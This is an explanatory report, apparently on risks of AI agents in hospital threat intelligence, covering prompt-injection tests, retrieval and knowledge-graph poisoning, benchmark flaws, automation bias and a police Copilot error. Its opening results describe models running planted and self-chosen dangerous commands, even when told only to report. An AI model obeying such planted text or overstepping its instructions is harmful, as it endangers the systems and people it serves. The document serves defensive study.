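| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command on harmless logs | Ran the planted command when told only to report |
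|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet never ran a planted command, but in 19.4% of trials it ran a dangerous command of its own. It never did so on harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced it. Opus ran dangerous commands about as often with planted text as without it, so there is no similar evidence that the text influenced Opus. Detecting an attack did not guarantee safety either. In one case, Gemini identified a command as suspicious, removed the part that sent data to an outsider, and ran the rest.

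Shah also cites a real incident in which an attacker planted a prompt in the code editor add-on for Amazon Q Developer, an AI programming assistant. The prompt instructed the assistant to delete stored files and shut down servers. It was in the product's own code, not in a page or log the assistant had gathered, so the incident is only a partial precedent for the hospital's agent.

### Poisoned stores

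A false web page can do more harm once it is in an agent's own store, because it can then mislead every later search on the subject, not just one that happens to find it on the web. *TRIS* (2026) describes the standard attack, PoisonedRAG, in which someone adds a few documents to the store. Each document has to rank highly for a chosen question and lead the model to a chosen answer. The attacker doesn't need to break into the store if it automatically copies public feeds and blogs.

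A few documents can dominate search results when little else covers the subject. Jia and colleagues added ten false passages about a threat group in each of five test cases, using a collection of about 300 excerpts. One search returned only false passages, and an agent that started from them could compound the error in its later searches.

Knowledge graphs, which link groups, malware and techniques, have the same weakness. Ranade and colleagues fed a fake report about the SolarWinds hack, discovered in 2020, into software that extracts such links. The software added false techniques to the entry for the hack, and a later search for attacks using one of those techniques returned SolarWinds. The graph stored only the link, without the odd wording that might have made a reader suspicious.

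*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds that attackers can plant records in an agent's memory, where they affect its later plans and actions. Public reference databases can also be manipulated. McAfee researchers described an attack in which someone uploaded altered copies of ransomware to VirusTotal, and security systems that relied on its data classified the copies as genuine ransomware. Looking up an indicator there is a useful check, but outsiders can influence the result.

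### Few tests include an attacker

Palmieri and colleagues surveyed agentic systems and reported in July 2026 that researchers had tested them "exclusively under benign conditions". Mezzi and colleagues also left attackers out of their tests on full threat reports, reasoning that language models had serious problems even without one. Testing this way is reasonable for studying ordinary errors, but the scores don't measure how a system handles planted sources.

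Jin and Shin's system ARBITRA, published in October 2026, is a partial exception. It extracts ATT&CK codes from a report but doesn't search for reports itself. Three language models trained on labelled reports each propose codes, and the system accepts any code that all three propose. For each disputed code, the models write arguments for and against it, and the system accepts the code if its score, based on those arguments, is high enough.

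Jin and Shin altered the test reports by adding unsupported claims about techniques, mixing in passages from unrelated reports, and rewording passages so that real techniques were harder to recognise.

| | Original reports | False claims added | Other reports mixed in | Techniques disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARBITRA, precision | 72.2% | 66.2% | 65.7% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5, precision | 33.5% | 26.6% | 27.8% | 32.0% |
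| ARBITRA, recall | 63.5% | 57.6% | 55.1% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.5, recall | 56.1% | 51.2% | 50.4% | 51.1% |

Jin and Shin say that ARBITRA lost half as much precision as GPT-5.5, measured as a percentage of each system's original score (7.0% on average against 14.0%). In percentage points, ARBITRA lost slightly more precision (5.0 against 4.7), and it also lost more recall under every alteration. ARBITRA still extracts better from altered reports, mainly because its original scores were much higher. That lead probably comes partly from training on reports from the same collection as the test.

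Shah's agents read planted text and could act on it, but their job was to repair cloud systems. None of these experiments tested a threat intelligence agent from its first search to its finished report. The hospital would have to plant its own false pages and hidden instructions to find out how its agent responds.

### Containing hidden instructions

The operator's first defence is to treat everything the agent gathers as data. The operator uses software to mark where each page or log field begins and ends, and to tell the model that nothing inside is an instruction. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, this cut the success rate of false claims of authority from 68% to 15% in classification tasks, but forged log endings still altered 75% of summaries.

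Filters that scan for hidden instructions are unreliable. Shah tested three on 32 texts he had planted in logs. Each detected at most one, although they recognised the same texts outside the logs. Filters also miss plausible false statements, because these contain no instructions to detect. Even when a text does contain instructions, they are hard to judge, because honest threat reports routinely tell readers to block one address or ignore alerts about another. The fictional blog post by Jia and colleagues ended with such advice.

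A stronger design separates reading from acting. One model reads outside text but has no tools, and it returns only a few fixed fields, such as an address, a date and a claim type. Ordinary code checks their format, and a second model, which never sees the original text, decides what to do next. A hidden instruction in the text then can't directly trigger a tool. Shah's results support limiting the agent's role, since telling the agents only to report reduced planted commands to 2% of trials or fewer for seven of the eight models. But this limit was only an instruction, and Llama failed to follow it in 30% of trials. Even with separation, the reading model can still put a false value in a valid field. Attacks on summaries with a fixed choice of answers succeeded 38% of the time.

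Restricting the agent's tools and credentials limits the damage if it is fooled anyway. Shah recommends approving read requests automatically, asking a person before any change, and blocking changes to access rights. The hospital's agent could then read the firewall's settings but not alter them. This protects the hospital's systems from a hijacked agent, but the head of security could still make the same change after reading a false report that recommends it. A read-only agent can also leak information through its search queries, so the operator needs to limit those too.

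### Containing false content

New sources should go into quarantine, where the agent can read them, and cite them with a warning, but can't add their claims to the permanent store or act on them. Before AI agents did this work, *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (2018) proposed a similar safeguard, checking incoming posts with a reputation engine.

Jia and colleagues use a version of PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages. A language model judges which later documents build on earlier ones, and each document passes part of its score to those it builds on. The system also lowers the scores of old documents and takes account of the author's record. It retrieves twice as many passages as it needs, ranked by similarity to the question, and keeps the half with the highest scores. This changed the answer about the attacker's domain from "harmless"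 to "unknown". The model answered four of the five cases about threat groups correctly and declined to answer the other.

Five cases are too few to show how often this works, and the method has two weaknesses. First, it gives low scores to genuine first warnings from unknown authors, and Jia and colleagues did not measure how often that happens. A quarantined warning about a new danger should therefore go to a person quickly instead of waiting for its source to gain a reputation. Second, repetition raises a claim's score, so circular reporting can make a false claim seem more credible. An attacker could also raise the score by publishing follow-up articles, or by posting accurate reports for months before the false one.

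The operator should require independent corroboration for claims with serious consequences. These include claims that an address is safe, because attackers gain as much from keeping their own server unblocked as from getting an innocent one blocked. A single planted post would fail this test, but a coordinated set might pass. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tests research agents with generated sets of this kind, which repeat one false conclusion in several document styles under the names of invented institutions.

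Independent investigators can make the same mistake if the intruders planted the same false flag at several hospitals. Corroboration is stronger when it comes from different kinds of evidence, such as malware, servers and the intruders' working hours, because the intruders would have had to fake all of them. A hospital's own logs can help check some claims if the analyst separates what the server recorded, such as connection times, from what the visitor typed. An intruder who controls the server may be able to change both.

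Some false claims will still get through, so the operator must be able to remove them. This takes the records that *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) uses to trace bad answers back to poisoned text: for each answer, the question, the identifiers of the retrieved documents and the exact passages given to the model. If Vendor B's post turns out to be false, the hospital can delete it along with every link and summary derived from it, rebuild the search index and rerun the affected questions. This is easier if the hospital keeps dated copies of the store and requires the agent to save the old version of any entry it overwrites.

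This kind of tracing starts only when someone reports a bad answer. A planted claim that nobody doubts will stay in the store, so uncorroborated entries should have an expiry date, after which the agent must check them again before using them.

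## Testing a system before relying on it

Before relying on an agent, a hospital should test it with planted false pages and hidden instructions. It should also test how well the agent does ordinary work, such as choosing articles, finding sources, extracting facts and writing them up. Published benchmarks cover parts of this work, and their weaknesses show what an in-house test should do differently.

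### Microsoft's workflow benchmark

Chen and colleagues built the CyberThreat-Eval benchmark from the daily work of Microsoft's threat intelligence team. It has 488 articles for triage, 55 incidents for search, 1,310 indicators and 1,565 ATT&CK labels for extraction, and 412 articles for writing about the attacker and the root cause. They tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

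The triage results are easier to judge as counts. Given short descriptions of the articles, GPT-4o had a precision of 0.359 and a recall of 0.990. The only whole numbers that fit both ratios are 99 relevant articles among the 488, and 273 articles accepted by GPT-4o, of which 98 were relevant. The counts for the other rows can be worked out the same way.

| Filter | Articles accepted | Relevant ones among them | Relevant ones missed |
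|---|---|---|---|
| None (accept everything) | 488 | 99 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, descriptions | 273 | 98 | 1 |
| o3-mini, descriptions | 226 | 90 | 9 |
| GPT-4o, full articles | 326 | 99 | 0 |
| o3-mini, full articles | 242 | 92 | 7 |

An analyst who used GPT-4o as a filter would have 215 fewer articles to read and would miss one relevant article. That reduction is useful, even though most of the articles GPT-4o accepted were irrelevant. All four models accepted more irrelevant articles when given the full text instead of descriptions.

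The models gave the same priority score as the analysts 55% to 60% of the time. On average, their scores differed from the analysts' by about half a point, apparently toward less urgency. The average doesn't show whether the models made many small mistakes or a few large ones, such as scoring a 1 as a 5.

In the search test, GPT-4o found an average of 3.54 pages per incident that added something to the seed article. But the model that judged these pages checked only whether a page contained a new fact, not whether the fact was true, so a post blaming the wrong group would have counted as a success. The test also had no list of pages that a good search should find, so it could not measure what the models missed.

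For indicators, precision ranged from 69% for the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to 88% for the fine-tuned GPT-4o. The results don't include recall, so a model could have scored well by returning only the easiest indicators. One model reported a software revision identifier as the hash of a malicious file, which could send an analyst searching the hospital's computers for a file that doesn't exist. Another gave the real ATT&CK code T1556.004, which covers authentication on network devices, but labelled it as a way of bypassing a Windows security prompt. Software can catch that mistake by checking both the code and the name against the ATT&CK catalogue.

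ATT&CK codes were much harder. GPT-4o had a precision of 28% and a recall of 23%. If those figures count every label equally, it found about 355 of the 1,565 codes and assigned about 920 wrong ones. o3-mini assigned fewer codes, about 275 right and 515 wrong. Assigning codes takes judgement, so some of the "wrong" ones may be defensible codes that the annotators left out. But newer models still do poorly on whole reports, as GPT-5.5 did in Jin and Shin's tests.

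The narratives received scores from 1 to 5 on six criteria. GPT-4o averaged 1.5 for accuracy when describing attackers and 3.5 when explaining root causes, perhaps because articles often explain how an attack worked but say little about who was behind it. Analysts complained more about sparse descriptions than false ones. o3-mini scored higher on both tasks, averaging 3.7 and 4.6. The fine-tuned GPT-4o's scores for describing attackers are within 0.001 of o3-mini's on all six criteria. Two different models are very unlikely to match so closely over 412 articles, so one set of scores may be a mistake.

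### How much the Threat Research Agent improved the results

Chen and colleagues also ran each of the four models with Microsoft's Threat Research Agent, which adds searches, database checks and expert guidance. Each cell below gives the result for the model alone, then with the agent.

| Model | Indicator precision | ATT&CK precision | ATT&CK recall | Relevance of attacker narratives (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
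| GPT-4o | 82.4% / 85.0% | 27.9% / 30.7% | 22.7% / 21.6% | 1.5 / 2.9 |
| o3-mini | 85.0% / 88.6% | 34.8% / 41.9% | 17.6% / 15.6% | 4.0 / 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 88.5% / 90.3% | 23.9% / 25.1% | 18.5% / 18.4% | 4.0 / 4.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 69.4% / 74.7% | 17.7% / 21.1% | 14.1% / 13.6% | 2.5 / 4.1 |

The agent improved precision for every model and slightly reduced recall on ATT&CK codes. This was a good trade for o3-mini, which assigned about 180 fewer wrong codes and about 30 fewer correct ones. Descriptions of attackers improved most where they had been worst. Explanations of root causes changed little, and became less complete for two of the four models.

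Chen and colleagues write that the agent raised indicator precision by 26 percentage points for all the models, but their table shows gains of 1.9 to 5.3 points. GPT-4o gained 2.6 points, so the figure of 26 may come from a misplaced decimal point.

The paper also reports that o3-mini's precision on ATT&CK codes rose from 0.28 to 0.42, but 0.28 was GPT-4o's starting score. o3-mini started at 0.35, so its gain was half as large as reported. The final score given for the fine-tuned GPT-4o belongs to the ordinary version. The text also states that scores for relevance, clarity and coherence in the attacker narratives consistently rose above 4.5. In the table, no model reached 4.5 for relevance, and GPT-4o stayed below 4 on all three. A buyer who read only the text would expect far more from the agent than Microsoft measured.

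### When a model marks the answers

GPT-4o, one of the models being tested, produced the narrative scores. It gave its own descriptions of attackers the lowest scores of the four, so the scores show no obvious bias towards its own output. Chen and colleagues at one point attribute these scores to expert judges, but the experts only helped write the criteria and checked the model's judgements on about 100 articles. After two rounds of changes to the prompt, the model's judgements matched the experts' more than 95% of the time. If the experts measured this on the articles they had used to improve the prompt, agreement on new articles may be lower.

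Under these criteria, a narrative gets full marks for accuracy if it perfectly reflects the original article. This is a bigger limitation for threat intelligence, because a model that faithfully repeats a false attribution would get a 5 for accuracy.

When errors are rare, a judge can also agree with experts on most claims and still be unreliable. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 claims, of which 20 are wrong. A judge that approved every claim would agree with the experts 98% of the time but catch no errors. A judge that is right 95% of the time on both true and false claims would flag 19 of the 20 wrong claims, but also 49 of the 980 right ones. The measured error rate would be 6.8%, more than three times the true 2%, and nearly three-quarters of the flags would be false alarms.

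A hospital that uses a model as a judge therefore needs to know the share of wrong claims it catches and the share of right claims it flags. It should measure both on claims that people have marked right or wrong and that nobody used to write the judge's prompt. It can then use these figures to estimate the true error rate. If the judge flags 6.8% of all claims, catches 95% of wrong ones and flags 5% of right ones, the estimate is (6.8% − 5%) / (95% − 5%) = 2%. This is more accurate than the 6.8% total, but a person still has to find out which flagged claims are wrong.

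### One measured hallucination rate

Few researchers have measured how often a finished intelligence system makes things up. In their July 2026 survey of 74 studies, Palmieri and colleagues found that more than twenty named hallucination as a concern, but only one measured it from the original question to the final output. One in 48 describes this gap more fairly than one in 74, because they checked only 48 papers in detail for such a measurement, and fourteen of the 74 covered unrelated subjects such as quantum computing and surgery.

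In the one measurement, Allam found a hallucination rate of 4% using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model, with a purpose-built document store. The system had a factual accuracy of 92% and a citation accuracy of 96%, and it failed to complete 11% of its tasks. If the accuracy and hallucination figures cover the same claims, about half of the factual errors were not hallucinations.

Palmieri and colleagues treat the 4% as the lowest rate to expect under favourable conditions. Allam's data are private, so nobody else can repeat the test, and a store of selected documents is easier to work with than the open web. The survey includes only tests of intelligence systems on intelligence data, so it leaves out the citation tests of general research agents. Those tests suggest that unsupported claims are common, but they don't measure the hallucination rate in threat intelligence either.

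### Quizzes and workflow tests

Many security benchmarks test what a model knows rather than how well it does an analyst's work. Palmieri and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 91.25% on CyberMetric, a multiple-choice test on which 30 human experts averaged 72.24%. On CyberThreat-Eval, GPT-4o assigned ATT&CK codes with a precision of only 28%. These results are compatible because a multiple-choice test includes the right answer among the options, while an analyst has to work out which behaviours in a long report should get a code.

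CTIBench contains both kinds of task. Its multiple-choice questions cover topics such as attack patterns, threat actors and ways to detect attacks (*Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, 2025). Its other tasks include matching a known flaw to its type of weakness, predicting the flaw's severity, extracting ATT&CK techniques and naming the attacker (*Bridging the First-Hour Gap*, 2026). Meng and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions from CTIBench as investigation scenarios because they thought the quiz format could inflate scores.

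AthenaBench extends CTIBench with material drawn continuously from ATT&CK and the US vulnerability database. This helps because a model can't have memorised a flaw that became public after its training. AthenaBench also includes a task in which models recommend defences for an attack scenario. GPT models wrote most of the scenarios and people reviewed them, so the scenarios may be tidier than real incidents.

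Other tests cover particular skills. *AttackSeqBench* (2025) tests whether models understand the order of events in an attack, a skill its creators found missing from earlier benchmarks. *CTIConnect* (2025) tests whether models can combine different kinds of source, including vendors that use different names for the same group. *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) cites this benchmark as CTIArena and reports that models did much better when they could retrieve documents. It also describes ExCyTIn-Bench, which uses security logs, and CyberSOCEval, which covers malware and threat reports. The table matches some of these tests to the hospital question.

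| Test | Closest part of the hospital question |
|---|---|
| CyberMetric | Knowing what a security term means |
| CTIBench, AthenaBench | Naming a group from a report that somebody has already selected |
| CTIConnect | Combining sources that use different names |
| CyberSOCEval | Interpreting malware found on a server |
| ExCyTIn-Bench | Investigating the hospital's own logs |
| CTI-REALM | Turning a report into a rule that detects the intruders |
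| CyberThreat-Eval | Sorting articles, searching and drafting |

Results on one type of test poorly predict results on another. Chakraborty and colleagues cite CAIBench, on which models scored about 70% on knowledge but between 20% and 40% on multi-step adversarial scenarios. They also report that reasoning models gained less on CyberSOCEval than in mathematics and programming.

### A test that follows the agent's steps

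Chakraborty and colleagues' benchmark gives an agent a description of an attack. The agent searches 37 public threat reports, explores logs from attacks that Microsoft staged on its own systems, and writes a rule to detect the attack. Ordinary code checks which log entries the agent's query returns. A language model, GPT-5-Mini, judges what code can't, such as whether the agent chose a relevant report. The quality of the final rule makes up 65% of the score, and the earlier steps make up the rest.

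Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of 16 model configurations, at 0.637 out of 1. The configurations averaged 0.585 for attacks on Linux machines but only 0.282 for cloud attacks, all of which required connecting evidence across several logs. Investigating an intrusion that starts with a stolen account and ends with encrypted servers probably requires this too.

Scoring an agent's steps as well as its result helps developers see where it fails, but it can also distort comparisons. When Chakraborty and colleagues removed the tools for reading threat reports, the overall scores of the five models they tested fell by 0.08 to 0.15. However, up to 0.125 of the overall score is for finding the right report, which an agent can't do without the tools. The quality of the final rule, scored from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.01 to 0.07, which is weaker support for their conclusion that such reports are essential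 for writing good rules. The reports may have mattered little because the task descriptions already explained the behaviour to look for.

The benchmark also shows why repeated runs can't replace new cases. The researchers ran five models three times on each of 25 tasks and report a 95% confidence interval of 0.553 to 0.673 for Claude Opus 4.6, which is what 75 independent tasks would give. But they attribute most of the variation to differences between tasks, so the repeat runs added little independent evidence. If they added none, the interval would be about 0.51 to 0.72 and would include the average scores of three of the other four models.

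### How scoring choices change the results

Small technical choices can change which model appears best, even when the questions and models stay the same. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight security benchmarks, including CTIBench, AthenaBench and CyberMetric, using ten models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In one CTIBench task, the scoring software could read only two of Gemma 4's 1,000 answers. Both were correct, and because the software ignored unreadable answers, Gemma scored 100%. Counting the unreadable answers as wrong would have given it 0.2%. With a consistent method for reading the answers, it scored 70.9%.

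GPT-5.4 initially scored 0.3% on another benchmark, SecEval. The test limited answers to five tokens, but the service that ran the model required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The 0.3% came from letters in the error messages that happened to match the right answers. With the limit raised, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

Attribution scores varied by up to 70 percentage points depending on how strictly the tests treated group names. A strict rule might reject "Fancy Bear" when the expected answer is APT28, another name for the same group, while CTIBench's lenient version also accepts related groups. The hospital's test should count aliases as correct but not related groups, which could be different gangs with different servers.

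CTIBench and AthenaBench both test attribution, but their rankings of the ten models had an agreement of only 0.24, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. When the researchers applied the same scoring rules to all eight benchmarks, nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one of them. All four models specialised in security fell by three to seven places on one knowledge test. If a vendor claims that its specialised model tops a ranking, that position may therefore depend more on the scoring rules than on the model.

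The answer keys contain mistakes too. Berriche and colleagues flagged questions on which most models disagreed with the key. An automated checker with search access examined 998 of them and found the key wrong in 238 (24%). The error rate across all the questions is probably much lower, since the researchers had selected suspicious ones.

Adding more benchmarks may not help a buyer much. A single general measure of performance accounted for 95% of the variation in scores across the 23 tasks, so most tasks separated strong models from weak ones without revealing particular skills. The audit's scoring method also relies on a language model to read and judge answers, and it is meant to expose scoring problems rather than to be the correct way to score.

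### Designing an in-house test

Published tests can help a buyer draw up a shortlist, but they don't show how an agent handles the hospital's own logs, its usual sources and the decisions its staff must make. Neither CyberThreat-Eval nor CTI-REALM scores how an agent deals with contradictory reports or unanswerable questions. A group of hospitals could share the work of running a test like this one.

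1. Choose about 60 incidents that became public after the model's training cutoff, the date of its most recent training data.
2. Save the pages and logs that were available at the time of each incident, and let the agent search only those.
3. Before running the agent, write down what a good report on each incident should contain.
4. Include some questions that nobody can answer and some with conflicting sources.
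5. Run the agent several times on each case, and give a sample of the cases to analysts who have the same material.
6. Remove the authors' names and have people mark individual claims in the reports.
7. Weight the errors by the harm they would do.

The cutoff matters because a model that read about an incident during training may name the group from memory. Live search can also spoil the test, since the agent may find a later article that gives the answer. Saved copies prevent this but don't test how well the agent searches the live web, so the hospitals should also run it on a few current incidents and mark the results weeks later.

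Markers should score each claim twice, once for whether its source supports it and once for whether it is true. The list of expected findings lets them count omissions, such as a missed advisory about a second group. If a claim contradicts the list, they should recheck the list as well as the claim, since the list may be wrong.

An agent should decline questions that have no answer. One that always declines would score perfectly on these, so the markers should report both the share of unanswerable questions it declined and the share of answerable ones it got right. The cases with conflicting sources should cover different causes of disagreement, such as old data and separate incidents. Planted falsehoods and hidden instructions belong in a separate set with its own score, because an average could hide a weakness that an attacker would use every time.

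Running each case perhaps five times shows how often the agent's answers change. Its error rate should be compared with that of analysts, because a 3% rate may be better or worse than what the hospitals have now. Microsoft's analysts take several hours per incident, so it may be practical to compare only 15 or 20 cases. A cost comparison should include the time people spend checking the agent's reports.

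Weighting can reverse the ranking of two agents, as in this invented example.

| Error | Weight | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date or other minor detail | 1 | 12 | 3 |
| Wrong ATT&CK code | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Failure to report a flaw that attackers are using | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Advice to block a laboratory's address | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| **Number of errors** | | **16** | **6** |
| **Weighted total** | | **20** | **55** |

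Agent 2 makes fewer errors but would do more harm. The people who would deal with the consequences, including clinical staff, should set the weights before anyone sees the results. The hospitals should also list each serious error, because the total depends on weights that are partly guesses.

Berriche and colleagues recommend storing the raw outputs and recording the exact prompt, model version, settings and date. The markers can then re-mark the outputs under a different rule, such as one about group names, without running the agent again. When the supplier changes the model, the hospitals should repeat the test, replacing any cases older than the new model's cutoff.

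### How many claims to check

An agent can make no errors in a small test and still be wrong fairly often in use. If it gets 4.9% of its claims wrong and the errors are independent, it has about a 5% chance (0.951^60) of making no errors in 60 claims. A perfect score on 60 claims therefore rules out error rates above about 5% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of claims, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 claims without an error. The table gives the highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence.

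| Errors found | 60 claims checked | 300 claims checked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 10.1% | 2.1% |

A single error in 300 claims is enough to miss the 1% target. To meet it, the hospitals would need about 470 claims with no more than one error. They should set the number of claims in advance, since adding claims until the result looks good would make the agent appear safer than it is.

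Claims in one report are rarely independent. Suppose the 60 claims come from six reports, and all ten claims in each report depend on the same source. The test then amounts to six independent checks, and even if it finds no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 39%. Marking five randomly chosen claims from each of 60 cases is better than marking every claim in a few long reports. The five claims from each case may still share a source, so the 300 claims are worth between 60 and 300 independent ones.

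Choosing between two good agents takes even more work. The markers would need to check about 1,100 independent claims from each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 2% and 4%. Using the same cases for both helps somewhat, because neither agent benefits from easier questions. If the hospitals can't mark that many claims, they can treat the agents as equally accurate and choose on cost or on how easy the reports are to check.

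No practical test can confirm that an error rate is very low. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent claims without a mistake. If wrongly blocking a laboratory's address even once in 1,000 times is unacceptable, the hospital can't rely on a test score and should require approval before the agent blocks any address.

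## What human reviewers catch and miss

Requiring approval before the agent blocks an address protects the hospital only if the person approving notices when the agent is wrong. Experiments since the 1990s show that people often don't notice, even with contrary evidence in front of them.

### Accepting wrong advice and missing what the machine missed

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. The hospital's reviewer would make one by approving a block on 203.0.113.7 even though the hospital's own records show a laboratory now uses that address. In an error of omission, a person overlooks something because the machine didn't flag it. The reviewer would make one by never considering a second group because the draft names only one.

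In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. The researchers told the students that the gauges were always right. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, while students without it missed 3% of those events. Students with the aid followed its wrong advice 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

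Professionals make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) put airline pilots in a simulator and showed them a false engine fire warning. The other instruments showed a normal engine, but every pilot who received the warning shut the engine down. About two-thirds later remembered at least one confirming sign that had never appeared. A reviewer's memory of checking a claim is therefore weak evidence that they checked it.

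Rare errors are also harder to spot. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search for a target object in cluttered images, much like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in 100 did. Reading a report is a different task, so the figures may not carry over. But if the effect does, reviewers will miss a larger share of an agent's errors as the agent makes fewer of them.

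Some people accept a system's output simply because they don't know what it means. HMICFRS, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, examined facial recognition searches in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*. It found that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they must corroborate a possible match through further enquiries. In a related Home Office survey of 779 users of the police database, about a third did not know that a match falls short of the legal standard for identification evidence, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Only 13% of eligible users answered, so the share among all users could be quite different. Training can correct this kind of misunderstanding, but Skitka's students already knew that the gauges were more reliable than the aid.

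### Studies of people using language models

In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors trained to use AI still scored lower when its advice contained errors. The 44 doctors, who had all taken a course on using AI, diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for doctors who received only sound advice. All the doctors were free to ignore the model, but many of those who received wrong advice evidently relied on it too often.

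Most evidence from security teams covers how analysts use models, and little of it covers how many errors they catch. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at a security operations centre sent to a language model over ten months. In most queries, the analysts asked the model to interpret technical data, such as an unfamiliar command, or to improve a piece of writing. They seldom asked it for a verdict, and most conversations lasted one to three turns.

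Asking a chatbot narrow questions keeps the decision with the analyst and limits the damage from a wrong answer. An analyst who asks what one command does can often test the answer at once. An agent's finished report on a set of hospital intrusions contains dozens of conclusions to check, along with a ready-made account of how they fit together. Analysts' good habits with a chatbot may therefore not carry over to reviewing an agent's report. Few experiments have planted errors in such reports and counted how many of them threat intelligence analysts find, so the best available estimates come from medicine, aviation and general question answering.

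### Do explanations, citations and stated confidence help?

Developers often add explanations so that people can spot bad reasoning. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people AI recommendations on three tasks, two on judging the sentiment of reviews and one on answering law school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. They did not make the person and AI together more accurate than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

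In an experiment with 308 people who answered factual questions, Sunnie Kim, Vaughan and colleagues similarly found that a language model's explanations increased reliance on its answers, whether correct or incorrect (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). People relied less on incorrect answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

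It makes sense that explanations and sources have different effects, because a source gives the reviewer something outside the model to compare with the answer, while an explanation is more output from the same model. But if the source is itself wrong, as Vendor B's post might be, opening it may only make the reviewer more confident in the mistake.

Stating doubt can also help. In an earlier experiment with 404 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) tested answers to medical questions that began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". People agreed with these answers less often and were more accurate overall, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong ones. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. The wording of doubt therefore affects readers even when the underlying probability is the same, so an organisation has reason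 to test its standard probability terms on the people who will read them.

Warnings from a poorly calibrated model can do harm, however, because they may flag the wrong sentences and lead the reviewer to check the others less carefully.

### The match that never took place

A British police case shows how a false claim can get through several layers of review. On 6 November 2025, the football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without away supporters. Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which the city council convenes to advise on event safety, had recommended barring them after briefings from West Midlands Police. The force stated in one document that Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, in the Europa Conference League. That match never took place. West Ham were in a different competition that season and played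 Olympiacos that evening, so anyone who checked a fixture list would have found the mistake.

The claim's route is unusually well documented. The force's then chief constable set out most of it in a letter to Parliament's Home Affairs Committee (Guildford, 2026). The chief inspector of police forces covered the rest in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter to the Home Secretary. In British policing, a gold commander sets the strategy for an operation, a silver commander plans how to carry it out, and bronze commanders each run one part of it.

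| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2025 | The force's intelligence manager asks Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, about Maccabi's last match in the UK and emails the result to the silver commander, who notes it in his plan |
| 17 September | The intelligence manager includes the match in a briefing to the first gold meeting |
| 7 October | The silver commander briefs the Safety Advisory Group orally |
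| 10 October | The gold commander sends the group's chair a letter with false statements about Maccabi supporters in Amsterdam |
| 16 October | After another oral briefing, the group advises Aston Villa to give Maccabi supporters no tickets |
| 24 October | The group reconsiders, using a written police report that includes the West Ham match |
| 1 December | Guildford tells MPs that the match came from "social media scraping" and denies that it came from an AI search |
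| 6 January 2026 | Guildford tells MPs that the force does not use AI and that the match came from a Google search |
| 9 January | Guildford learns that the intelligence manager used Copilot |

At least four sets of people had a chance to question the match before the game: the silver commander, the gold meeting, the senior officers who approved the written report, and the Safety Advisory Group. If each had independently had an even chance of catching it, there would have been about a 6% chance that all four missed it. But each probably assumed that somebody earlier had checked. The force could also have compared Copilot's answer with its football officer's Google search, but Guildford does not say what that search found.

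The force did not properly validate everything it relied on, because the people best placed to check were partly left out. Cooke found that some material in the written report had not passed through the force's intelligence structure, and that the bronze commander for intelligence had not helped prepare the report.

Only the first step clearly involved accepting a machine's answer. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reports that evidence from the force suggests the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that the chief constable and assistant chief constable did not know about it at first. Officers who didn't know that a claim came from Copilot were trusting a colleague, so a warning about the dangers of AI would not have prompted them to check it. They might have checked it if a note of its origin had stayed with it from the email to the final report.

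An interviewee from the force told inspectors that the match was "an AI hallucination". That is likely, but neither Cooke nor Guildford reproduces Copilot's answer, so Copilot may have repeated false information from a web page. Saving the question, the answer and any links on 5 September would have settled this within minutes.

### How the errors came to light

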